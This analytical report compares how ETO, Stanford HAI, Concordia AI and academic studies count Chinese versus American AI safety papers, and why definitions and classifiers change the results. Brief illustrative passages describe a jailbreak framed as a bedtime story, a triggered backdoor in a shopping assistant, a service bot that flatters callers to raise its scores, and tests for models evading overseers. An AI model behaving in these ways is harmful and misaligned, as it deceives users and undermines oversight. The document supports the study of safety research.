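# Chinese technical AI safety research measured through publications

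## What is counted when AI safety research is compared by country

AI safety research is technical work on preventing harm from AI systems. Most of it is published as papers, so analysts can measure it like any branch of science, by counting publications, authors and citations, a method called bibliometrics. Comparisons between the United States and China draw particular attention because organisations in those two countries build most of the world's leading models. In 2025 American organisations released 50 notable models and Chinese organisations released 30, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

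China publishes more AI papers than any other country, yet the best-known count of safety papers, by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), puts it far behind the United States. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that 25% of all AI articles from 2017 to 2022 had authors at Chinese organisations and 18% had authors at American ones. For safety articles, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which uses the same database and years, reports 12% for China and 40% for the United States. Safety papers made up 1% of Chinese AI papers from 2017 to 2021 and 5% of American ones, according to ETO figures reported by the news site Semafor in *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. Later editions of the count show a smaller gap, with China still second.

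Another count reverses the ranking. Each year Stanford HAI counts papers on "responsible AI", a category that includes safety, at six leading conferences. For 2025 it found 812 papers from China and 394 from the United States, compared with 322 and 788 a year earlier. Some of that change is probably an artefact, because the American count halved while the total for the six conferences rose by 19%, and a research community of that size seldom loses half its output in a year. Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's lead in AI publishing generally.

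A writer can cite a respectable source for the claim that China trails by a wide margin in AI safety research or for the claim that it leads by two to one, because the two teams counted different things.

### The research itself

Five strands of technical work recur in the literature on China.

Robustness is a model's ability to keep behaving correctly when its inputs change. Adversarial robustness concerns inputs that someone has altered on purpose. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign can make a car's camera read it as a speed limit sign. Jailbreaks are the equivalent inputs for chatbots. They make a model produce what its safety training should have made it refuse. A simple jailbreak is to ask for burglary instructions in the form of a bedtime story.

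A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model, often by tampering with the training data, and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a shopping assistant with a backdoor might compare prices honestly until a customer types a particular phrase, and then always buy the same brand, whatever the price. Ordinary testing rarely finds backdoors because the testers do not know the trigger.

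Alignment means making a model follow its designers' intentions and the values they chose for it. Suppose a company wants a customer-service bot to solve callers' problems, and trains it to earn high satisfaction scores. The bot may learn to flatter callers and leave their problems unsolved, because flattery also raises its scores. Much alignment research looks for better training signals, for example by having people compare a model's answers and training the model to give the kind they prefer.

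Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by studying its internal workings. When a bank's fraud detector blocks a payment, for example, they look inside the model for the signals that led to the decision instead of testing it on more payments.

In frontier evaluation, testers check the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities or tendencies. For example, they test whether a chatbot can give an amateur useful help with growing a pathogen, or whether it tries to get around its overseers.

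The strands overlap, and organisations sort them differently. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based group that works on AI safety, uses a similar scheme in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). The report defines monitoring to include "trojans", another word for backdoors, but a few pages later it lists a paper on backdoor attacks under robustness. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) arranges the field by stage of work, starting with assessing risk and moving on to building trustworthy systems. The Chinese word *anquan* adds to the difficulty because it covers both safety (protection from harm that AI systems cause) and security (protection of the systems from attack).

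### Four decisions behind every count

Measuring a country's AI safety research by its publications requires choosing which database to search, which papers in it are about AI safety, which country each paper belongs to, and whether to count papers or citations.

The choice of database partly determines which kinds of publication are counted. In most sciences, research is published mainly in journals after expert review, which can take a year or more. Computer scientists also write for journals, but they rely heavily on two faster routes, preprints and conferences. A preprint is a manuscript posted online before peer review, or without ever undergoing it. Most AI preprints appear on arXiv, a free repository where a paper can be public within days of its completion. Conference papers in computer science are reviewed in full, and acceptance at a leading conference counts as proper publication,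 whereas in many other disciplines a conference talk is a preliminary step toward a journal article. Computer scientists use these routes largely because they are fast. A paper about the weaknesses of one language model, for example, quickly loses value once the model's developer releases the next one.

Journals publish more AI papers overall than repositories or conferences do. Stanford HAI counted about 124,000 journal articles in 2024, compared with about 62,500 papers in repositories such as arXiv and 62,000 at conferences. Those proportions will shift a little as preprints from 2024 are formally published and databases finish indexing that year's papers.

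Stanford HAI's responsible-AI tally covers four large general conferences (AAAI, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS) and two smaller ones on ethics and society (AIES and FAccT). This gives a consistent sample of prominent work but excludes all journals and any preprint that never appeared at one of the six conferences. ETO searches a corpus of hundreds of millions of articles, but it includes only those with an English title or abstract, so it misses work that exists only in Chinese. It also misses research that companies or governments don't publish.

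The next decision is which topics count as safety research. It probably has the largest effect, because the field has no agreed boundary. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* describes its own definition as very broad. ETO trained a machine learning model to pick out matching articles, and it warns that the model sometimes includes papers that do not belong, so all its totals are estimates. The prominent clusters of work ETO found in its first edition included data poisoning, which is a common way of planting backdoors, as well as gender bias and algorithmic fairness.

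Stanford HAI searches for keywords instead, and its category is wider still. It covers security and safety, fairness and bias, transparency and explainability, and privacy and data governance. Security and safety was the largest of these in 2025, with 641 papers. The national totals are for the whole category, so readers can't tell from them how many of the 812 Chinese papers concern safety in the sense used here.

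Other analysts combine the two techniques. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller compiled 216 safety and ethics keywords by hand, used a language model to check the matching papers, and kept 6,442. The count still depends on how safety is defined. When *Whose Safety?* (2026) reclassified a large share of those papers under a narrower definition, only about 27% of the ones labelled "safety" kept the label.

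Concordia AI uses the strictest definition. It counts only papers on frontier models, which it defines as the most capable general models and narrower models with dangerous uses, and it acknowledges that this excludes many safety-relevant papers on smaller models. It found nearly 15 Chinese papers a month in the six months before its May 2024 report. ETO lists 6,772 articles with Chinese authors from 2019 to 2024, an average of more than 90 a month. The periods differ, but most of the gap comes from how each group defines safety research.

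The third decision is which country to assign a paper to. Analysts usually go by the author's employer, so a paper by a Chinese citizen working at Stanford counts as American. When a paper has authors from several countries, some analysts credit each country with a whole paper (full counting) and others divide the credit among them (fractional counting). For many papers, the database contains no usable affiliation.

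Two counts of AI research as a whole show how much such choices can change a result. Both use OpenAlex, a free catalogue of more than 245 million research outputs. Stanford HAI puts China's share of AI publications at 17.8% in 2024. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) puts it at nearly 36% in 2025. More than half of the difference comes from how the counts treat papers with no identified country. Stanford HAI could not identify a country for 39% of the 2024 papers but kept them in the total. Without them, China's share would be about 29%. Hung's national shares add up to 100%, so unassigned papers do not lower them. The rest of the difference must have other causes. Hung identifies AI papers by different labels, uses provisional data for a later year, and divides credit for joint papers between countries, while Stanford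 HAI gives each country full credit.

Changes over time call for the same caution. Stanford HAI reports that the American share of AI publications fell by three percentage points in 2024, to 7.3%. The share of papers with no known country jumped in the same year, probably because the database's coverage changed. Some American papers may therefore have been counted as having no known country.

Last, the analyst must decide whether to count papers or citations. Citations are a rough sign of influence, and counting them can change how countries rank. In ETO's figures for AI as a whole, China publishes the most articles, but American authors appear on 36% of top-cited articles (the 10% with the most citations in each publication year) and Chinese authors on 31%.

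Citations can be counted in several ways. Stanford HAI found that Chinese papers received 20.6% of all citations to AI publications in 2024 and American papers 12.6%, but the United States contributed to 46 of that year's 100 most-cited papers and China to 41. A country can rank high in total citations by publishing a great deal, while a few famous papers can raise its count in the top 100. The top 100 also keeps changing for years as citations accumulate, so the order of the two countries could still change. Either way, China's position has improved since 2021, when it had 33 of the top 100 and the United States had 64.

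### The Chinese institutions that recur

Universities and state institutes produce most of the Chinese safety work in these counts. Tencent, the most prolific Chinese company in ETO's safety data, has 162 articles from 2019 to 2024, far fewer than the leading university.

- Tsinghua University, in Beijing, has 588 safety articles in the same data, second in the world to Carnegie Mellon University's 646. Its recent work includes a security framework for AI agents, which it wrote with the financial technology company Ant Group, as Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China reported in 2026.
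- The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a national organisation that runs research institutes across the country, ranks third in the world on safety with 494 articles and first on AI articles of every kind.
- Peking University, also in Beijing, is home to a group around Yang Yaodong that works on alignment, and to researchers who have studied backdoors in AI agents.
- Fudan University, in Shanghai, has a language-processing group that publishes on making models forget harmful material, on watermarks for machine-written text, and on the safety of models that use software tools.
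- Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute that builds safety tests and has published, with Concordia AI, a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* Its director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs a Chinese standards group concerned with AI safety.

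## The Emerging Technology Observatory's global count of AI safety papers

ETO is a data project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. CSET has received more than $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a charity backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who is a major advocate of AI safety, according to Semafor.

ETO publishes its count in the Research Almanac, an online dashboard, and has issued it for three overlapping six-year periods. In all three, 12% of the world's AI safety papers have an author at a Chinese organisation, although the number of these papers nearly doubled between the earliest edition and the latest. The American share falls from 40% to 30% to 21%, but much of that fall probably comes from gaps and corrections in ETO's data.

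### How ETO builds the count

The papers come from the Merged Academic Corpus, a private database of more than 280 million scholarly articles. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) fills it from arXiv, OpenAlex, The Lens, Semantic Scholar and Papers with Code, according to its *Documentation* for the corpus. The same paper often appears in several of these sources, for instance as a preprint and again as a conference paper. Broadly, ETO treats two records as one paper if they match on any two of title, abstract, reference list and digital identifier, or on one of those plus the year or the authors' surnames. It dates the paper by the earliest record.

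ETO then runs two filters over every paper with an English title or abstract. The first identifies AI papers, using a model that ETO trained on arXiv papers, which authors label by subject. The second identifies safety research among those AI papers. ETO defines safety research as work on making AI systems do their intended job in real-world conditions with few harmful side effects. This includes research on robustness, explainability, alignment, unwanted bias, monitoring, and the testing of systems in use. It excludes most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, most policy papers, and philosophical argument about what fairness is. It also excludes papers on making models more accurate in general, though accuracy has some bearing on safety.

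To train the safety filter, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 papers and marked each one as safety research or not. CSET colleagues independently marked 256 of the papers, and their labels matched ETO's 75% of the time. ETO also wrote 83 rough rules, most of them searches for particular words, used them to label these papers and 15,000 unmarked ones, and trained the model on the resulting labels. In a test against the staff's judgements, 73% of the papers the model picked were safety research, and it found 80% of the safety papers. These errors bias a comparison between countries only if the model makes more of them on one country's papers.

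According to its *Documentation* for the Almanac, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses full counting, so an article by two researchers at Stanford and one at Tsinghua adds one paper to the American count and one to the Chinese count. Where it can, ETO looks up each employer's country in a registry of research organisations. An article with no usable affiliation counts towards the world total but not towards any country's, which lowers every country's percentage. There seem to be a great many such articles.

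### The three editions

| Period | All safety papers | United States | China | Chinese papers per American paper | Growth over the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% (about 12,000) | 12% (about 3,600) | 0.30 | 315% worldwide |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% (about 13,500) | 12% (about 5,400) | 0.40 | 312% worldwide |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% (11,829) | 12% (6,772) | 0.57 | 66% United States, 365% China |

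The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) gave rounded totals and percentages for the two earlier periods, so the national counts in those rows are the totals multiplied by the percentages. For 2019–2024, ETO gave exact national counts, and the total of 56,000 comes from dividing those counts by the national shares.

### Why the American figures fall

Between the 2017–2022 and 2018–2023 editions, the American share fell by ten points although the number of American papers rose, probably because many of the newer papers have no recorded country. The world total grew by about 15,000. American papers account for roughly 1,500 of that increase, Chinese papers for 1,800 and European papers for 2,400. The European figure is based on ETO's shares for Europe, which were 19% in the earlier edition and 18% in the later one. That leaves more than 9,000 additional papers not attributed to any of those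 places. Researchers elsewhere are unlikely to have written so many, since India, Canada, Australia and Japan together have fewer than 6,000 papers in all six years of the 2019–2024 edition.

The latest figures show the same gap. The ten leading countries have about 31,800 of the 56,000 papers, and even that total counts some joint papers more than once. Japan is tenth with 931. Accounting for the rest would take about 25 more countries, each publishing almost as many papers as Japan.

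From the 2018–2023 edition to the 2019–2024 edition, the American count fell from about 13,500 to 11,829, while the world total grew by some 11,000. The two periods differ only in that 2024 replaces 2018. American output was 66% higher in 2024 than in 2019, so the swap should have raised the count. ETO therefore no longer credits the United States with roughly 1,700 or more papers that it once did.

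ETO revised the corpus in October 2025, and the 2019–2024 edition uses the revised version, according to *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. The change log lists changes to the data sources, the method of identifying authors' organisations, and the sorting of papers into research fields. The change in sorting should not affect the AI and AI safety counts, because they rely on separate models.

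The main change to the sources was the removal of Web of Science, a commercial database that CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* had listed among the corpus's six sources. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* puts the loss at roughly 7% of publications, spread fairly evenly across regions and fields. Seven per cent of 13,500 is about 950 papers, which would explain little more than half of the fall.

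The new method of identifying organisations is the more likely explanation for the rest. ETO used to take most affiliations as its sources supplied them. It now runs the raw text through its own matching software, which added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and corrected errors in others. ETO warns that some publication counts fell as a result, but gives no breakdown by country or field. The rankings of organisations also changed more than one new year of papers could easily explain. In the 2018–2023 edition, Google ranked first, and Tsinghua, in fifth place, was the only top-ten organisation outside the United States. In the 2019–2024 edition, Tsinghua is second, and three of the top ten are outside the United States.

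The safety filter is probably not the cause, since the change log has no entry for it. The AI filter is harder to rule out, because every safety paper has to pass it and ETO has at some point replaced the filter's underlying language model. The log has no date for that switch.

### China's output relative to America's

The number of Chinese papers per American paper is a better guide than each country's share of the world total, because that total includes many papers with no country assigned. The ratio rises from 0.30 to 0.40 to 0.57, and the increases are too large to result from rounding.

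The ratio in any one edition is reliable only if missing affiliations are about equally common among Chinese and American papers. If 30% of American papers lacked a country and only 10% of Chinese papers did, a true ratio of 0.50 would appear as 0.64. Comparing editions is even riskier when the data have changed between them, as they did before the 2019–2024 edition. Part of the increase from 0.40 to 0.57 may be due to a correction of old American figures.

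The growth rates within the 2019–2024 edition avoid that second problem because they all come from one version of the corpus. Chinese researchers published 4.65 times as many safety papers in 2024 as in 2019, and American researchers 1.66 times as many, so the annual ratio of Chinese to American papers grew 2.8-fold. If output in both countries had grown steadily, Chinese researchers would have published about 0.30 papers per American paper in 2019 and about 0.85 in 2024. These two figures are only illustrative, since growth is seldom steady and ETO's records for the latest two years may be materially incomplete.

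It seems very unlikely that missing affiliations produced the whole change, because nearly two-thirds of American papers from 2024 would have to lack country data while no Chinese papers did. China was therefore almost certainly catching up in this body of English-language work, though the pace is uncertain.

### How much of each country's AI research is about safety

China publishes so many AI papers that even a large number of safety papers could be a small part of its AI research. Analysts of science often adjust for total output with an activity index, which here is a country's share of the world's safety papers divided by its share of the world's AI papers. A value of 1 means safety papers make up the same proportion of the country's AI papers as they do worldwide.

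Both shares have to come from the same source. For 2017–2022, the shares of all AI papers come from a companion post by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) on AI research as a whole. For 2019–2024, ETO counts 459,932 Chinese AI papers and 261,681 American ones.

| Period | Country | Share of safety papers | Share of all AI papers | Activity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | China | 12% | 25% | 0.48 |
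| 2017–2022 | United States | 40% | 18% | 2.2 |
| 2019–2024 | China | 12% | 25% | 0.48 |
| 2019–2024 | United States | 21% | 14% | 1.5 |

On these figures, Chinese researchers publish about half as many safety papers as expected from the country's total AI output. The index is probably slightly too low for both China and the United States. The ten leading countries account for about 69% of all AI papers but only 56% of safety papers, which suggests that safety papers lack a recorded country more often. When shares are calculated from the ten leading countries' papers alone, the index for 2019–2024 is 0.59 for China and 1.8 for the United States.

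Safety papers made up 1.5% of Chinese AI papers and 4.5% of American ones in 2019–2024, so the American share was three times as large. The gap was wider in the 2017–2022 edition, although the 2025 revision makes the two editions hard to compare exactly.

From 2019 to 2024, the number of Chinese AI papers of all kinds grew by 119% and the number of Chinese safety papers by 365%, so safety's share of the country's AI research more than doubled. In the United States, safety's share grew by about 23%. China's index was still 0.48 in both periods because safety's share of AI research also rose worldwide, from roughly 2.5% of papers to 3% between the two editions.

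### Why the 36% figure does not belong in this calculation

Hung's study of OpenAlex data gives a more up-to-date figure for China's share of AI publications, nearly 36%. Because the 12% and 36% figures measure different things, dividing 12 by 36 would give China a misleading index of 0.33, a third of the expected safety output instead of a half.

Hung's 36% is for 2025 alone, while ETO's 12% covers 2019 to 2024. In Hung's series, China's share was 20.6% in 2020 and did not reach 33% until 2024. Hung also uses fractional counting. If a paper has four authors in the United States, one in China and one in France, Hung credits China with a sixth of a paper, whereas ETO would credit it with a whole one. Papers with no recorded country lower ETO's percentages but not Hung's.

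Hung and ETO define "AI paper" differently. Hung counts only papers that OpenAlex labels as artificial intelligence or machine learning, which excludes computer vision papers without either label. ETO counts every paper its models tag as computer vision, language processing or robotics.

An analyst could in principle calculate both of China's shares fairly from OpenAlex, an open database, using one rule for dividing credit. ETO has released an overlay that applies the same AI and safety filters to OpenAlex records, as ETO's *Documentation* for the tool describes.

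### An earlier count from the same centre

Before the Almanac existed, CSET had tried another way of finding safety research. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) started from a map that groups papers by their citations to one another. They found 42 groups in which at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5% used words from a list of safety terms. After reading titles and samples of abstracts, they kept eight groups, which together contained 15,197 papers.

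Three of the eight clusters, with 6,154 papers, dealt with robustness. Two, with 5,004 papers, dealt with interpretability. The other three, with 4,039 papers, dealt with reward learning, in which a system infers its goal from people's behaviour or feedback. American researchers published the most in each area, while China's position varied. China's robustness output grew rapidly between 2018 and 2020, mostly in a field focused on adversarial inputs. In interpretability, China was far behind the United States, while the European Union was a close second. Toner and Acharya suggest that European privacy law, which has provisions on explaining automated decisions, may have encouraged the European work. In reward learning, China had risen to third, behind the United States and the European Union.

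These numbers do not extend ETO's series back in time, because they count every paper in a cluster, including some unrelated to safety, and miss safety papers in other clusters. The reward learning clusters were the weakest fit. Much of the work in them concerned robots that copy human demonstrations, and Toner and Acharya were unsure how much of it was relevant to safety. The study is still a useful check on the American lead, because the corpus at that time included CNKI (China National Knowledge Infrastructure), the main database of Chinese-language scholarship. A search with Chinese keywords found no further clusters.

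The study also gives a reason to be careful with the activity index, since China's figure of 0.48 averages over topics in which Chinese researchers were very active and others they had barely taken up.

### Stanford's conference count

The country figures in Stanford HAI's AI Index are the main recent evidence against ETO's ranking. In that count of responsible-AI papers at six conferences, China had 0.41 papers for each American paper in 2024 and 2.06 in 2025, a much faster change than any in ETO's ratio.

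Stanford HAI does not seem to have changed which papers it selected for 2024, because its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gave the same total for that year, 1,278. If part of the reversal is an artefact, the more likely cause is how Stanford HAI assigned papers to countries in one of the two years.

Some of the change may be real, since ETO's growth rates also show China closing the gap in safety. But Stanford HAI credits the United States with the most responsible-AI papers for 2019 to 2025 as a whole, so the Chinese lead is based on a single year.

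Stanford HAI's count evidently credits a joint paper in full to each place involved, as ETO's does. Its ten leading places have 1,811 papers between them in 2025, although the conferences accepted only 1,521. It lists Hong Kong separately, with 98 papers, and does not include it in China's 812. The two counts differ more in subject matter, because Stanford HAI includes privacy and data governance, which accounted for 248 papers in 2025 and which ETO mostly leaves out.

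A keyword count this broad can also hide changes in what researchers work on. Stanford HAI reports that responsible AI's share of papers at the four large general conferences has stayed around 8% since 2019. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used a language model to read the title and abstract of every paper accepted at three of those conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The share classified as safety research rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

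## Two classifications of the same papers as AI safety research

Counts of AI safety research differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell how much the definition alone matters. Two studies come close to isolating its effect because they classified the same 4,317 conference papers. Roytburg and Miller labelled 1,882 of them as safety research in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Silva and Oduro kept that label for only about 514 in *Whose Safety?*.

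Roytburg and Miller studied how often safety researchers and ethics researchers work together, and Silva and Oduro studied how safety research deals with racism against Black people. Neither team sorted its papers by country, so comparing their classifications shows how the definition of AI safety research changes the size of the field, but China's share has to be worked out separately.

### How each team sorted the papers

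Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve conferences. Their keywords, 114 for safety and 102 for ethics, matched 11,831 of these. Some safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", are specific to the field, but others, such as "testing" and "validation", could appear in almost any machine learning paper. Roytburg and Miller therefore used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify, from the title and abstract of each match, whether the paper's main topic was safety or ethics. This excluded 46% of the matches.

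The instructions to Gemini described safety as technical work to make advanced AI systems robust, reliable and likely to behave as intended. They listed robustness, interpretability, value alignment and catastrophic risk, and excluded ordinary cybersecurity.

Silva and Oduro used a language model rather than keywords because the same word can have several meanings. "Alignment", for instance, can refer to lining up two images. The model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, sorted 69,290 papers from ten conferences into four classes based on their titles and abstracts: ethics, safety, general machine learning, and reliability and explanation. The safety class covered research on aligning or understanding highly capable systems, or on protecting against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A second round with more detailed questions removed papers in which safety was only a side issue, leaving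 2,182 safety papers.

Silva and Oduro matched papers by title to compare the two sets of labels. They found 4,317 of the 5,446 papers that Roytburg and Miller took from conferences both teams covered. The table shows Roytburg and Miller's label on the left, followed by the classes that Silva and Oduro's model assigned in its first round.

| Original label | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability and explanation | General machine learning |
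|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

### Why they agree on ethics but not on safety

The two teams describe ethics in much the same way, as research on bias, privacy, accountability and other social harms. Ethics papers also have a distinctive vocabulary and some conferences of their own, such as FAccT. Silva and Oduro classified 96.6% of the matched FAccT papers as either ethics or safety, compared with 37.3% of those from NeurIPS, a general machine learning conference.

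The two teams define safety differently. Silva and Oduro have a separate class for work on the robustness of narrow models, estimates of uncertainty, and explanations of a model's decisions after the fact. They put 31.0% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller classified as safety in this class. They suggest that readers who prefer a broader definition can count this class as safety, but doing so raises the agreement between the two classifications only to 58%.

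Most of the remaining disagreement concerns the 32.1% of papers classified as general machine learning. According to Silva and Oduro, these papers use safety terms in a different sense. Their example is conservative reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, or from records of past trials, but makes deliberately cautious estimates. A paper on this method can fit a definition that requires systems to be "reliable" even if its authors were only trying to improve performance.

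The choice of language model probably matters much less. When Silva and Oduro gave their instructions to a second model, from a different developer, the two models assigned the same class to an estimated 95% of papers. Many of those were easy cases of general machine learning, but agreement was still high when corrected for chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

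Silva and Oduro's safety class also probably includes papers that are missing from Roytburg and Miller's collection. It has 900 confirmed papers from 2020 to 2024, but only about 678 of the matched papers, from all six years, are in it, so at least 220 of the 900 have no match in Roytburg and Miller's collection. Some of these may be unmatched because a title changed, but the keyword search or Gemini probably missed others.

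### Broad and narrow definitions

The table compares these two definitions with the one the Emerging Technology Observatory uses for its global count. "In" means that a topic counts as safety research under that definition.

| Topic | Emerging Technology Observatory | Roytburg and Miller | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | In | In | In for language models and agents, out for narrow vision models |
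| Fairness and bias | In, except for arguments about what fairness is | Out (ethics) | Out (ethics), unless the paper treats bias mainly as a safety problem of frontier models |
| Explainability | In | In | In if it gives general insight into how models work, otherwise out |
| Privacy | Mostly out | Out (ethics) | Out (ethics), except for attacks that extract training data from language models |
| Content moderation | No specific rule | Out (ethics), but reducing a model's own harmful output is in | No specific rule, but guardrails on language models are in |

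Content moderation is hard to classify because the term covers two kinds of filter. One removes hateful posts that people write on a social network, and the other stops a chatbot from producing hateful text. The Observatory excludes research that uses AI to solve problems that would exist without AI, so it would probably exclude a paper on the first filter and include one on the second.

Some older counts were even broader. *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) included privacy, ethics and policy as well as robustness, fairness and explainability. At the other extreme, Concordia AI includes only work on frontier models.

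*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits safety to unintended harm in settings without an attacker. Under that definition, research on adversarial inputs, jailbreaks and backdoors would count as security. However, the Observatory includes adversarial inputs in AI safety, and Silva and Oduro include jailbreaks.

### How moving one topic changes China's share

Toner and Acharya found that Chinese output on robustness was growing quickly by 2020, so counting robustness as AI safety research or leaving it out could greatly change China's total. The following figures are invented and ignore papers with authors in more than one place.

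| | Robustness papers | Other safety papers | All safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| United States | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Elsewhere | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| World | 1,600 | 3,400 | 5,000 |
| China's share | 37.5% | 11.8% | 20% |

Counting robustness as safety research raises China's share of the world's safety papers from 11.8% to 20%. It also raises the number of Chinese safety papers from less than a third of the US number to half.

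China's overall share is a weighted average of its shares in the two columns, so adding a topic raises a country's share only if the country has a larger share of that topic than of everything else. The change equals the gap between those two shares multiplied by the topic's fraction of the enlarged total. Here the gap is 25.7 percentage points and robustness makes up 32% of the papers, so including robustness raises China's share by 8.2 points. Adding fairness or explainability would lower China's share if Chinese researchers published relatively little on the added topic.

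### The case for each definition

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends a broad definition of safety research that includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems. It argues that methods for addressing small harms also apply to large ones. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both appear in the text they learn from, and interpretability and training on human preferences are useful whatever the size of the harm.

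They also argue that a definition restricted to catastrophes draws an arbitrary boundary. Two teams can run nearly the same experiment on an existing model, and only one may describe it as preparation for more dangerous systems. This is a problem for anyone who counts papers from their abstracts. If Chinese authors mentioned catastrophic risk less often than American authors who did the same work, a narrow count would understate Chinese research.

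One worry about the broad definition is that research on catastrophes would lose its priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it reduced harm more than the alternatives, which they suspect it would not. Their reply addresses how to run a research field, but it doesn't help someone who wants to measure work on catastrophic risk. A broad count could double because of papers on biased hiring software even if research on loss of control did not grow.

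The main argument for a narrow definition is that it covers the risks people worry about most with advanced AI. *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026) calls the two terms fuzzy and overlapping, but associates safety more with the transformative effects of future systems, including threats to human existence. Silva and Oduro think their definition leaves out too much, but they chose it because AI companies use a similar one to decide which risks require them to act. They also put reliability in a separate class, which keeps general improvements in performance from being counted as progress on safety.

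Yet their own results weaken this argument. Only 28 of their 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about controlling AI systems that might resist, scheming and deception, tests of dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) make up 72%. Defending the narrow definition on the grounds that these topics help to prevent catastrophes indirectly would rely on the same claim that methods carry over, and by that claim the definition should also include much of the excluded robustness research.

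Narrow counts can also be too small for comparisons between countries. Silva and Oduro found only 34 safety papers from 2020 across their ten conferences, so a single paper would have changed a country's share by about three percentage points.

A broad definition is probably better for estimating how many researchers in a country have relevant skills. An analyst estimating how much work a country does on catastrophic risk would have to count papers by topic, because even a narrow safety total consists mostly of papers on other subjects.

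### Precision, recall and the correction

Even with an agreed definition, a classifier makes mistakes. Precision is the proportion of the papers it flags that are safety research. Recall is the proportion of all safety papers that it flags. A classifier that accepts only obvious cases can have high precision but low recall, because it misses the rest.

The two rates can be used to correct a count. The number of correctly flagged papers equals the number flagged multiplied by precision. It also equals the true number of safety papers multiplied by recall. Setting these equal and solving for the true number gives:

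true count = papers flagged × precision ÷ recall

The Emerging Technology Observatory's classifier has a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. If it flags 1,000 papers, about 731 are correctly flagged. Those 731 are 79.8% of the real total, which is therefore about 916, so the raw count is about 9% too high.

This correction depends on the 73.1% precision measured in the test. The Observatory chose its labelled papers partly from conferences and workshops relevant to safety, so safety papers may well be rarer in the full database than in the test sample. If so, a larger share of the flagged papers would be unrelated to safety, and precision across all AI papers would be below 73.1%.

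Error rates from a small test can also differ from those of the full search for other reasons. Roytburg and Miller tested their keywords on 225 papers and found 90.7% of the safety papers, with a false positive rate of 41.3%. If the full search had wrongly accepted 41.3% of all unrelated papers, it would have returned around 40,000 of the original 102,329, but it returned 11,831. The recall figure is probably too high as well, because the safety papers in the test came from the same surveys as the keywords.

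### When the classifier errs more for one country

Applying the same precision and recall to every country changes the totals but not the ratios between countries. With the Observatory's rates, its 2019–2024 totals fall to about 6,200 for China and 10,800 for the United States, and the ratio is still about 0.57.

When a classifier's precision or recall differs between countries, it distorts the ratio of their paper counts. Suppose China and the United States each publish 1,000 safety papers. The classifier has a precision of 80% for both countries, but its recall is 80% for American papers and 60% for Chinese ones. It flags 1,000 American papers (1,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.8) and 750 Chinese papers (1,000 × 0.6 ÷ 0.8). China then appears to publish 25% fewer safety papers than the United States, although both publish the same number.

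The two kinds of error can also offset each other. If precision for Chinese papers were also 60%, the classifier would flag 1,000 of them, which is the right total, but 400 of those would not be about safety and it would have missed 400 safety papers.

Differences of this size are plausible because error rates vary widely between groups of papers. Gemini accepted 98% of Roytburg and Miller's keyword matches from the machine learning conference ICLR, but only 35% of those from language-processing conferences. A count based on keywords alone would therefore have exaggerated the output of any country whose researchers publish heavily on language processing. The language a paper is written in can also matter. CSET's *Identifying AI Research* recommends a trained classifier for English text and a keyword search for Chinese text, and the two methods are unlikely to make the same mistakes.

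The remedy is to check papers from each country by hand. Precision is fairly easy to measure, since a random sample of 200 flagged papers per country would usually estimate it to within about six percentage points. Recall is much harder, because checkers have to look for missed safety papers among the AI papers the classifier rejected. If the Observatory's published rates hold for both countries, about 3 in every 1,000 rejected Chinese papers are safety research, compared with about 9 in every 1,000 American ones. Checkers would then have to read tens of thousands of Chinese abstracts to find a hundred missed papers.

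## Concordia AI's count of Chinese frontier safety papers since 2023

Concordia AI picks the papers in its database by hand and includes only Chinese safety research on frontier models. Its *AI Safety in China* (2025) reports that Chinese institutions published about seven such papers a month in 2023 and 18 a month in 2024.

The number of papers almost certainly rose. It is much less clear whether safety became a larger share of Chinese research on large language models, because research on those models was growing quickly overall.

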